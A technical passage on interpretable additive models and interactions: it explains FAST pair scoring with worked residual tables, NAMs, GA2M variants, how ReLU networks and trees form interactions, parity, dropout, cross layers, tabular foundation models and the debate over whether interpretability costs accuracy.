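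Experts can also choose the terms. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained an EBM to imitate a neural network that controls the output of an offshore wind farm. The EBM had a curve for how far the farm had departed from its delivery schedule. That curve made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecasting errors regardless of what the grid needed, and nobody could justify this to the operator. The researchers replaced the curve with a pairwise term that combined the departure with the estimated forecasting error. Choosing every term for such reasons lowered the R² for matching the network's decisions from 0.61 to 0.57. LightGBM, a black-box ensemble of boosted trees, reached 0.72.

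### Scoring a pair with FAST

Fitting a full surface for every pair would be slow, so Lou and colleagues developed a quick test called FAST. For each pair, it fits a crude surface with a single cut on each feature and measures how much of the remaining error that surface removes.

Suppose a GAM predicts how many days patients stay in hospital. There are 90 patients, spread evenly over three age groups and three levels of blood pressure, so each cell of the table contains ten. The entries are sums of residuals, meaning actual days minus predicted days:

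| | Low pressure | Medium pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | +4 | +4 | −8 |
| Middle-aged | +4 | +4 | −8 |
| Old | −8 | −8 | +16 |

Every row and column adds up to zero because the curves for age and pressure already account for what each feature explains alone. The remaining differences come from an interaction between the two features. Old patients with high pressure stay 1.6 days longer on average than the GAM predicts.

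One cut on each feature divides the table into four quadrants, and the crude surface predicts the average residual in each. For a quadrant with n patients and a residual sum of S, predicting the average lowers the total squared error by S²/n. FAST tries every combination of cuts and scores the feature pair by the combination that lowers the error most.

To avoid going back to the patients for each combination, FAST builds a table of cumulative sums, in which each entry is the total of all cells above and to the left, including its own:

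| | Low | Up to medium | Up to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Up to middle-aged | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Up to old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take the cut between middle-aged and old together with the cut between medium and high pressure. The cumulative table gives 16 for the quadrant of younger patients with lower pressure. All younger patients together sum to 0, so those with high pressure must sum to −16. By the same subtraction, the old patients sum to −16 with lower pressure and +16 with high pressure. A matching table of counts gives 40, 20, 20 and 10 patients, so the reduction in squared error is

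16²/40 + 16²/20 + 16²/20 + 16²/10 = 57.6

The other three combinations of cuts give 14.4, 14.4 and 3.6, so the pair scores 57.6. FAST does this for every pair and ranks the pairs by score. It reads the data once per pair, after which each combination of cuts takes a few additions and divisions. Lou and colleagues used eight bins per feature, which gives 49 combinations per pair.

In a test with 10 features, 10,000 rows and 11 truly interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs first but placed a false pair above the eleventh. Fitting the GAM took several seconds, and the ranking then took less than a second. The method of Sorokina and colleagues, which compares full models with and without each interaction, ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week.

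FAST is less reliable when there are many features. With 100 features and 1,000 interactions, it needed at least a million rows to rank pairs reasonably well. Correlated features can also cause it to propose false interactions. Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature nearly a copy of one in a real interaction, and found that FAST could also propose the pair containing the irrelevant feature. When they fitted both pairs together, the weight of the false pair quickly shrank, so a false candidate need not damage the final model.

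With a single cut per variable, a strong but rapidly alternating interaction can also rank below a weak, simple one. For example, if the residuals form a four-by-four checkerboard of equal positive and negative cells, the cells within each quadrant largely cancel, and the best pair of cuts removes only 11% of the error that a full surface would remove.

### The original evidence

The 2012 study by Lou and colleagues tested curves without pairs on 11 real datasets and one artificial one, with 1,030 to 50,000 rows. It compared them mainly with a random forest. With errors scaled so that a GAM with smooth curves scored 1.00, the average across the real datasets was 1.45 for linear and logistic regression, 0.95 for the best GAM built from trees, and 0.84 for the random forest. Curves therefore closed most of the gap between linear models and forests. The largest remaining gap was in telling the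 letters A to M from N to Z, where the GAM misclassified 17.2% of cases and the forest 6.2%.

In 2013, Lou and colleagues tested additive models with added pairwise terms on ten datasets. In the table, the error is RMSE for the first five datasets and the percentage of misclassified cases for the other five.

| Dataset | GAM | GA2M | Random forest | Error removed by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (aircraft control) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 4% |
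| CompAct (computer activity) | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 | 8% |
| Pole (telecommunications) | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 | 51% |
| CalHousing (house prices) | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 13% |
| MSLR10k (search results) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 3% |
| Spambase (spam) | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 6% |
| Gisette (5,000 features) | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 26% |
| Magic | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 | 7% |
| Letter (A–M or N–Z) | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 | 52% |
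| Physics | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 | 2% |

On average, adding pairs reduced the GAM's error by 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for classification, which made the GA2M almost as accurate as the random forest. The GA2M beat the forest on three datasets. But the averages depend heavily on Pole and Letter, where pairs halved the error. On six of the ten datasets, the reduction was 8% or less.

Lou and colleagues suggest that the GA2M does so well because complicated functions of many features are hard to estimate from limited data. A model restricted to pairs of features misses some real structure, but it also fits less noise, and the two effects can cancel out.

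The choice of pairs mattered too. Gisette has about 12.5 million possible pairs. Adding 1,000 random pairs lowered the error from 3.95% to 3.53%, while adding the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest lowered it to 2.91%.

The five datasets with the most features each received 1,000 pairs, which is more heat maps than anyone is likely to study. The experiments therefore show that pairs are nearly enough for accuracy on these datasets, but they don't show that a short list of pairs would be. Random forests are also no longer the strongest competing method.

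### Other ways to build the curves and choose the pairs

Before tree-based GAMs, analysts usually built the curves from splines, which are smooth functions joined from polynomial pieces. Fitting them minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on bending:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ″(x)² dx

A large λ forces each curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely. Smooth curves are pleasant to look at, but Lou and colleagues found that they missed sharp changes. Such changes can be real, for example when water freezes or a bank applies a fixed threshold to loan applications.

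In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replaced the trees with neural networks. A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so it is a GAM without pairwise terms. Each network is opaque inside, but it has only one input, so a plot of its output describes it completely.

Ordinary networks also tend to learn curves that are too smooth. Agarwal and colleagues trained a network on 100 evenly spaced inputs with a random probability at each, and it did not fit the jumps even after long training. They introduced a hidden unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w. With w = 4, the slope is about 55, so a modest change in w can produce a steep step. On hospital data, however, NAMs with these units produced much more jagged curves than NAMs with standard units but had about the same AUC, 0.829, so accuracy alone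 can't show whether the jumps are real.

On California house prices, the NAM had an RMSE of 0.562, close to the 0.557 of an EBM, while an unrestricted neural network had 0.492. The NAM's curve for longitude jumped at San Francisco and Los Angeles. That curve adds the same amount to every place at the same longitude, city or desert, so some of the NAM's gap with the neural network may come from not having a term that combines latitude and longitude.

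NAMs can also be trained as part of a larger neural network, and several related outcomes can share the same curves, which is difficult with boosted trees.

Several later models add pairs. Enouen and Liu describe two of them, GAMI-Net and NODE-GAM. GAMI-Net selects its pairs through a three-stage training procedure with a hierarchy rule like the one for crossed terms. NODE-GAM uses differentiable decision trees, whose soft cuts let them be trained like a neural network. GRAND-SLAMIN also uses differentiable trees, but it selects the terms and learns their shapes in a single training run.

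To build their sparse interaction additive network (SIAN), Enouen and Liu first train an ordinary black-box neural network on all features and measure which groups of features interact in it. They then build an additive model with one small network for each selected group. They consider a group of three only if enough of the pairs within it have already been found to interact.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents CoGA2M, which returns to splines and includes every possible pair of features instead of selecting some. Each pair's surface is a weighted sum of products of one-feature splines at three levels of detail, which makes it more flexible than a single product but less flexible than an unconstrained heat map. The model is competitive with black boxes on a large benchmark.

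| Model | Shape functions | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Tables built from tiny trees | FAST on the residuals, or by hand |
| NAM | One neural network per feature | No pairs |
| GAMI-Net | Neural networks | In stages, with a hierarchy rule |
| NODE-GAM | Differentiable trees | During training, from all pairs |
| GRAND-SLAMIN | Differentiable trees | During training, with optional hierarchy |
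| SIAN | One neural network per group of features | Interactions found in an ordinary network |
| CoGA2M | Splines at three levels of detail | All pairs |

### Why most models stop at pairs

The formula extends to functions of three features, but triples usually far outnumber pairs, and each triple needs a much larger table. At 64 bins per feature, the heat map for a pair has 4,096 cells, while the table for a triple has 262,144. The California housing dataset has 20,640 rows, which is about five per cell of the heat map but one for every 13 cells of the three-way table. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that triples required too much computation and saw no significant improvement from them in initial experiments.

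Functions of three features are also hard to plot, because each needs a series of heat maps, one for each value or range of the third feature. InterpretML can fit these functions but doesn't graph them, although it reports their exact contribution to each prediction.

The reported gains from adding interactions are often small. In a worked example, InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. The log-loss was 0.2723 with curves alone, 0.2718 after adding ten pairs and 0.2715 after adding ten triples. These differences are tiny and come from a single split of the data, so they show little except that curves alone were nearly sufficient.

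In *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*, Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues (2021) fitted a GA2M, froze it and then trained one black-box term on all features to predict the remaining errors. The curves and heat maps stay unchanged, and the size of the extra term indicates how much of the prediction they leave out. The term lowered the test error by 1% to 2% on California house prices and by about 0.4% on a survey of café customers. In both cases, requiring some curves to only rise or only fall, based on common sense about the subject, helped more than the extra term.

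Enouen and Liu made the broadest comparison by training SIAN with different limits on the order of its interactions. The table gives the mean squared error on five datasets.

| Dataset | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order 5 | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
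| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

Pairs cut the error on bicycle rentals by two thirds, and triples then added almost nothing. For appliance energy use, even pairs made the predictions worse. On house prices, however, triples reduced the error by a further 8%. Enouen and Liu also extended NODE-GAM to triples, which lowered its error on the house price data from 0.222 to 0.175, or 21%. One three-way effect that SIAN found in this data involves latitude, longitude and the population of a census block. A high population went with higher prices on the rural northern coast, but the pattern differed in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

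Triples can therefore help a lot, and how much depends on the type of model as well as the data. Very large datasets may also support higher-order interactions. On 11 million simulated particle collisions, SIAN's AUC rose only from 0.795 with pairs to 0.802 with interactions up to order five, while an ordinary neural network reached 0.823.

### A three-way effect that pairs miss completely

Pairwise terms often suffice because single-feature and pairwise terms together capture part of most three-way effects. Suppose an alarm sounds only when three independent switches are all on, and each is on half the time. The best GAM explains 43% of the variation in the alarm, and the best GA2M explains 86%. The remaining 14% requires a term for all three switches.

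Parity is the opposite extreme. The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens when a model looks at only two of the bits:

| First two bits | Parity if the third bit is 0 | Parity if the third bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the outcome is the parity of three bits and all eight combinations are equally common, all three heat maps and all three curves are flat at 0.5. Flipping the third bit always reverses the parity but leaves any function of the first two bits unchanged, so no such function is correlated with parity. The same holds for the other pairs, and therefore for any sum of these functions. The best possible GA2M predicts 0.5 in every case, with an R² of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, however much data it has. A single three-way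 term or a decision tree with eight leaves represents parity perfectly.

FAST gives every pair a score of zero here, although each pair does interact by definition. The four-cell contrast for the first two bits is −2 when the third bit is 0 and +2 when it is 1. FAST averages over the third bit, so the two cancel. Squaring the contrast before averaging, as in the definition based on the mixed derivative, would reveal the interaction in any model that had learned parity. Friedman and Popescu's statistic for pairwise interactions in a trained model averages over the other features before squaring, so it would miss this interaction too. A search that builds triples only from pairs with high FAST scores would never reach the right one. InterpretML's example instead scores every triple directly, which is feasible with its 14 features but not with thousands.

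## How neural networks and tree ensembles form interactions

In small cases it is possible to follow exactly how neural networks and tree ensembles produce joint effects that nobody has listed.

### A product built from bends

The most common hidden unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. With two binary features, a single ReLU reproduces a crossed term:

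| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For k binary features, max(0, x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)) is 1 when all k are present and 0 otherwise, so one unit can represent an interaction of any order.

The match breaks down between 0 and 1. When both features are 0.5, the unit gives 0 and the product is 0.25. For real-valued features, a network can instead use the identity

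x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

Each square depends on only one number, a sum or a difference, and hidden units compute sums and differences easily. The network can then approximate the curve z² with straight segments, and each ReLU can add one bend.

Suppose both features lie between 0 and 1 and each segment is 0.5 wide. The sum then runs from 0 to 2 and the difference from −1 to 1, so each square takes four units. The eight units give 0.525 for 0.9 × 0.6, compared with the exact answer of 0.54, and their error never exceeds 0.016 within this range. Halving the segment width doubles the number of units and cuts the largest error to a quarter. Outside the range, the last segments continue as straight lines, so the same eight units give 4.5 for 3 × 3 instead of 9.

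### Many interactions in one unit, one interaction in many units

None of those eight units contains the product. It exists only in their weighted sum, and deleting any one of them distorts it.

The reverse also happens. With three binary features, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

so it holds three pairwise interactions and one of order three. Now add the output of a second unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals x₁x₂x₃. The third-order parts cancel. Each unit has a third-order interaction, but the network has none. A unit with nonzero weights on 20 features has room for more than a million interactions, of every order from 2 to 20.

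Trained networks show the same kind of overlap. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes it as superposition, in which training pushes networks to represent more concepts than they have units, so a single unit helps represent several unrelated concepts. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) likewise attributes the interactions it measured to the whole network rather than to particular units.

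### Why a tree's depth limits the order

A decision tree is a sum with one term per leaf. Suppose a tree tests whether age exceeds 60 and, if it does, whether blood pressure exceeds 140. It predicts 5 if both are true and 0 otherwise, so its prediction is 5 × [age > 60] × [pressure > 140], where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false.

In a tree of depth d, no path tests more than d features, so each leaf's part involves at most d features. The ensemble is a sum of such parts, so by the splitting test it has no interaction of order higher than d on the scale on which it adds up the trees. With depth one, each part involves at most one feature, so the ensemble is a GAM, like the main effects of an EBM. With depth two, it has the form of a GA2M, though it may have too many pairs for a person to review. With depth six and 100 features, there are about 1.2 billion possible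 groups of six. Limiting the number of leaves restricts interaction order much less, since a lopsided tree with 31 leaves can have a path with 30 tests.

Trees and networks also differ in which interactions they can represent easily. A tree can express the threshold rule for age and pressure exactly with two tests, whereas a ReLU network has to approximate each jump with a steep slope. But each test in an ordinary tree uses only one feature, as Seet and colleagues point out. A tree therefore needs many tests to decide whether a customer's spending exceeds their income, while a network can subtract one from the other in a single unit.

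### Simple effects tend to come first

A model that can represent an interaction won't necessarily learn it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates this direction from a small batch of rows at each step.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, tracked how neural networks form interactions during training on artificial tables with 1,500 rows and 25 features. To measure the interactions in a network, they trained boosted trees of depth one to imitate its output, then fitted trees of depth two, and then depth three, to what remained. The networks tended to learn simple functions first, but later in training many overfitted badly by relying on high-order interactions.

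Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that image and language networks follow a similar course. They treated parts of an input, such as ten patches of an image, as its features. They masked every combination of parts to calculate the joint effect of each group, much as the four-cell contrast does for a pair. Before training, the randomly initialized networks had mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase of training, these shrank and low-order interactions grew. In the second phase, the networks acquired interactions of steadily higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test error started to widen.

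Zhang and colleagues then asked which of these interactions carry over to new data. They trained one image network on half of a dataset and a second on the other half, and counted an interaction as general if it appeared in both. More than 70% of the first-order effects appeared in both networks, but only about 33% of the sixth-order ones did. After 8 of the 256 passes through the data, the network had mainly first- and second-order effects.

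This is good evidence that networks often start with low-order interactions, but most of it comes from one research group and concerns image patches and words, not columns of a table. A related paper by some of the same researchers, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found that low-order and high-order interactions are strong and middle-order ones weak. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because "order" there means how many other parts of the input are visible when two parts interact, not how many parts take part in the interaction.

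The cause is also disputed. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn averages first, then correlations, and only later more complex statistics. It offers another possible explanation, that networks learn the most frequent patterns first and these happen to be simple in real data. If so, networks might learn a frequent high-order interaction early.

### Parity, where there are no simple effects to start from

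A network can easily represent parity. If s is the sum of three bits, their parity is s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2), which takes three ReLU units, since s equals max(0, s). It is harder to find the right bits among many irrelevant ones. If all bit patterns are equally likely, the parity of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the outcome, even when the set is wrong by a single bit, so replacing wrong bits with right ones doesn't improve the correlation until the whole set is correct.

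Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on this problem, with 10 to 30 bits of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. For most of them, the error barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, and the exponent rose with the number of relevant bits. For example, if the steps grow as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter, doubling n makes training 4 times as long when k = 2 and 16 times as long when k = 4. On larger problems the growth was steeper.

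Barak and colleagues showed that the weights on the relevant bits grow gradually from the start, even while the error stays on a long plateau. Training is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky, because a blind search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

The data contain enough information to solve the problem quickly. Each row gives an equation about which bits belong to the hidden set. For instance, if only the first and third bits are 1 and the parity is 1, exactly one of those two bits is in the set. Standard linear algebra can usually solve these equations with slightly more rows than bits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that the difficulty comes from learning from averages over many rows, which can miss information in individual rows. The linear algebra method fails if some labels are wrong.

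The starting weights also matter. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) proves that descent can learn parity from a carefully designed start, but that learning it from a random start is hard if the updates contain noise. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. It proves that ordinary gradient descent needs more steps than any polynomial in the number of inputs to learn some functions that these networks can represent. The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent, and it describes the worst case, so most functions could still be easy to learn.

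Trees built one test at a time have the same problem. With three relevant bits out of 30, no first or second test reduces the error, except by chance. If a tree picks its first two tests at random, a given path has a 0.7% chance of starting with two relevant bits, after which testing the third clearly reduces the error.

Parity is an extreme case, though. In the earlier example of an alarm that needs three switches, each switch alone is correlated with the alarm, so training can learn these individual effects first and then refine them into the joint effect.

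### Dropout weakens high-order interactions

Dropout, a common method against overfitting, randomly sets each input or hidden unit to zero with probability p at each training step. The product of k features remains only if none of them is dropped, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, a single feature keeps 50% of its average effect, a pair 25%, a triple 12.5% and a group of four about 6%.

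Lengerich and colleagues prove that dropping inputs shrinks interactions in this way and also slows the learning of high-order ones. More data can overcome an ordinary weight penalty but not this bias, because dropout changes the relationship that the network is trained to fit. When dropout applies to hidden units, k counts the hidden units that act together, not the original features.

They first tested the idea on pure noise, where any interaction a network learns is false. Dropout reduced the false effects, especially higher-order ones. They then added k random features to a set of newsgroup documents, and a new category that was the correct label whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On New York bike-share data, which contain real interactions, the best rate was zero. Unlike dropout, weight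 decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping did not specifically target interactions.

Two networks with the same structure and data can therefore contain different interactions because of one training setting.

### A fixed product against a learned network

Recommendation systems offer a direct test of whether a network should have to learn multiplication from data. Many score a user and an item by the dot product (inner product) of two learned vectors, as a factorization machine does. In 2017, neural collaborative filtering replaced the dot product with a network that takes the two concatenated vectors as input. Since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, the network might seem at least as good as the dot product.

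Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, repeated the original comparison with a carefully tuned dot product. The data were film ratings from MovieLens and saved images from Pinterest. For each user, the researchers hid the most recent item, mixed it with 100 random ones and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten. The dot product beat the network on both datasets, at every vector length from 16 to 192. It also beat a hybrid that added a weighted product to the network:

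| Method | Hit rate, MovieLens | Hit rate, Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
| Network plus weighted product | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| Dot product | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |

The hybrid's results in the table come from an independent rerun. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the networks might do better with improved tuning or on other datasets. Rendle also invented factorization machines, so the dot product had the benefit of his expertise.

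In a second experiment, Rendle and colleagues avoided the question of tuning on real data by generating ratings from a known dot product plus noise. They set the noise to resemble that of the Netflix Prize and trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce the ratings. With vectors of length 128 and 100 ratings for each of 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. By comparison, participants in the Netflix Prize contest took about a year to lower the RMSE by 0.01. Wider networks and more data narrowed the gap, but longer vectors needed much more data.

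The network could represent the product but learned it inefficiently. Not all neural networks have this weakness. Rendle and colleagues note that many of the best ones have dot products built in, including transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

### Cross layers

Instead of replacing the network, engineers can give it layers that multiply. *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced such cross layers, and *DCN V2* (2020) made them more flexible. The newer layer computes

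xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where x₀ is the list of original inputs, xₗ is the output of the previous layer, Wₗ and bₗ are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the inputs are (x₁, x₂), the constants b₀ are zero, and W₀ puts x₂ in the first position and zero in the second. The output is then (x₁x₂ + x₁, x₂). The product has appeared in a single step, and the added xₗ keeps the original features. A second layer multiplies by the inputs again and can form products of three. With L layers, no product has more than L + 1 factors, so the number of layers limits the order much as depth does in a tree.

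The 2017 version used a learned vector instead of the matrix Wₗ, so each layer multiplied all the inputs by the same number. A full matrix gives each input its own multiplier.

*DCN V2* compares these models with a plain ReLU network on Criteo, a public dataset of advertising clicks. All the models were tuned extensively. The plain network reached an AUC of 0.8098, and the new cross layers combined with a network reached 0.8115. This means the combined model ranks the click above the non-click in about 17 more of every 10,000 pairs, a small difference that can still matter to a company showing billions of advertisements. The 2017 version scored 0.8099, practically the same as the plain network, and most other models with built-in products did no better. Explicit multiplication therefore does not guarantee an advantage over a well-tuned network. *DCN V2* also reports gains in accuracy and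 business results from several of Google's ranking systems.

Cross layers are still in use. *DCN^2* (Škrlj, Mramor and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version at the advertising company Teads that makes more than half a billion predictions per second. It beat DCN-V2 on logged data, in live tests and on four public datasets. Both models have built-in products, so the comparison doesn't show whether a plain network of the same size and tuning would have done as well. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) still uses DCN-V2 as a baseline, with three cross layers beside an ordinary network.

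Although the multiplication is explicit, its result is hard to interpret. The coefficient of a feature combination depends on entries from several weight matrices and, for categorical features, on learned vectors. As in a factorization machine, changing one coefficient also changes many others.

### Interactions taken from the rows of a table

All the models described so far fit their weights, branches or curves to the table being analysed. A tabular foundation model is instead trained in advance on many other tables. Its weights then stay fixed, and it takes the labelled rows of a new table as input together with the rows whose labels it has to predict.

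The main operation is attention, which transformers also use. Each item gets two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The dot product of one item's query with another's key determines how much information flows from the second item to the first. *TabPFN-3* describes three stages:

1. Attention within each column relates a value to the other values of the same feature.
2. Attention within each row combines the features and compresses them into one vector. Here the contribution of age can depend on blood pressure.
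3. Attention between rows lets the labelled rows inform one another and then passes information from them to the rows without labels.

In the final step of classification, the model compares the new row's vector with those of the labelled rows, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the labels. This resembles a search for the most similar past cases, except that every labelled row has some influence.

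Suppose the outcome is 1 when two binary features match and 0 when they differ, a pattern that no GAM can capture. For a new row (1, 1), the model might give a total weight of 0.9 to labelled rows that are also (1, 1) and 0.1 to rows that are (1, 0), and so predict a probability of 0.9. Reversing all the labels while keeping the similarities the same would change the prediction to 0.1 and reverse the sign of the interaction, with the network's parameters unchanged.

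TabPFN-3 learned this procedure entirely from artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps the overall design but has about four times as many weights (220 million) and describes each cell in more detail. For example, it adds the value's rank among the labelled rows of its column. Income and the logarithm of income have the same ranks, so the rank doesn't depend on which scale the analyst chose.

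A boosted tree ensemble or an ordinary neural network stores its interactions in the fitted model, though they may be scattered across it. In a tabular foundation model, the interactions depend on both the fixed weights and the labelled rows, so adding patients to the table or removing them can change how age and blood pressure interact in the next prediction.

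## Accuracy on tables of named features

A model that forms its own interactions can represent more than one that has to list them, but it doesn't necessarily predict better. Researchers have argued about this for at least 25 years.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction, and random forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability. He also thought that an analyst who interprets a model's coefficients learns about the model, and only indirectly about nature. If the model predicts poorly, it probably describes nature poorly, and conclusions drawn from it may be wrong even if they are clear.

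In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin rejected the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argued that for structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Rudin also pointed out that people who can read a model notice faults in the data, correct them and train again. This work may make a readable model more accurate in the end, but comparisons on fixed datasets leave it out.

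Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and data. Breiman wrote a decade before the GA2M, and the readable models he had in mind were mainly standard regressions and single trees. Rudin's claim covers tables with meaningful columns, not raw images or sound.

### Why noisy data may leave room for simple models

Breiman observed that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr used this effect to argue for simple models in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their "Rashomon set" contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. These models may disagree about individual cases, but if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

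Mathematically, suppose that every complex model has a simple model within a certain distance, where a short distance means similar predictions. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of that radius, it must contain a simple model, because the model at the ball's center is either simple or within that distance of a simple one.

A later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), explains why this condition may be common. Random errors in the outcomes make a model's measured performance less reliable, so analysts who check their models on held-out data tend to choose a simpler type of model. A larger share of the models of that type are nearly as good as the best one.

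On 1,000 test cases, a measured error rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 for an error rate of 2%. A one-point difference between two models could therefore easily be chance when error rates are near 25%, but is harder to dismiss when they are near 2%.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and a bank with millions of customers might profit from a difference too small to detect in 1,000 test cases. Under the theorem, a simple model exists if certain conditions hold, but those conditions are hard to check, and finding the model can take a lot of computation. The argument is weakest where the outcome follows the features closely, because then few models are nearly as accurate as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest looking for a simple model when several very different algorithms perform about equally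 well.

### Three steps on three datasets

The accuracy gap between a linear model and a flexible one has two parts, because the linear model lacks both curves and interactions. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, measured both parts while testing a new type of GA2M with simpler surfaces. The table shows the results on three datasets, where lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Model | Bike rentals (RMSE) | California house prices (RMSE) | Diabetes (AUC) |
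|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |

The Bikeshare dataset records the number of bike rentals in each of 17,379 hours. The hourly count has a standard deviation of about 181, so the three models account for roughly 39%, 70% and 93% of its variation. Adding curves reduced the typical error by 42 rentals, and adding pairs reduced it by another 50.

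The linear model does badly in part because it treats the hour as a number from 0 to 23, so its predictions can only rise or fall steadily through the day. An analyst who suspected that working days and weekends follow different daily patterns could give it 48 indicators, one for each hour on each type of day, which would let it represent the combined effect of hour and working day exactly. Much of the gap therefore comes from the choice of terms rather than a limit on what explicit terms can express.

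A single decision tree can form interactions of any order, but its error was 58.6, higher than that of the EBM with pairs. NODE-GAM, another GA2M, had an error of 57.6 even though it also uses curves and pairs. So how a model is fitted can matter as much as which interactions it allows. In the earlier test by Enouen and Liu, an ordinary neural network also had a much larger error on bicycle rentals than an additive model with pairs.

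By contrast, although the diabetes data cover 70,692 people and 21 health indicators, replacing a logistic regression with an EBM with pairs raises the AUC by only 0.006. In 1,000 comparisons between a person with diabetes and one without, the EBM ranks about six more correctly. Rudin has this kind of dataset in mind. Data like the bike data support Breiman's case against the simplest models, but not against explicit interactions.

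### Comparisons among glass-box models

A handful of datasets can support either side, so larger comparisons are more informative. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. According to the summary by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the study compared seven kinds of GAM, two classical readable methods (linear or logistic regression and decision trees) and five black boxes (random forests, two neural networks, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which are widely used forms of gradient boosting). The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes. This is good evidence against a large, general loss of accuracy, but 20 datasets are too few to rule out a small one, and the study did not include tabular foundation models.

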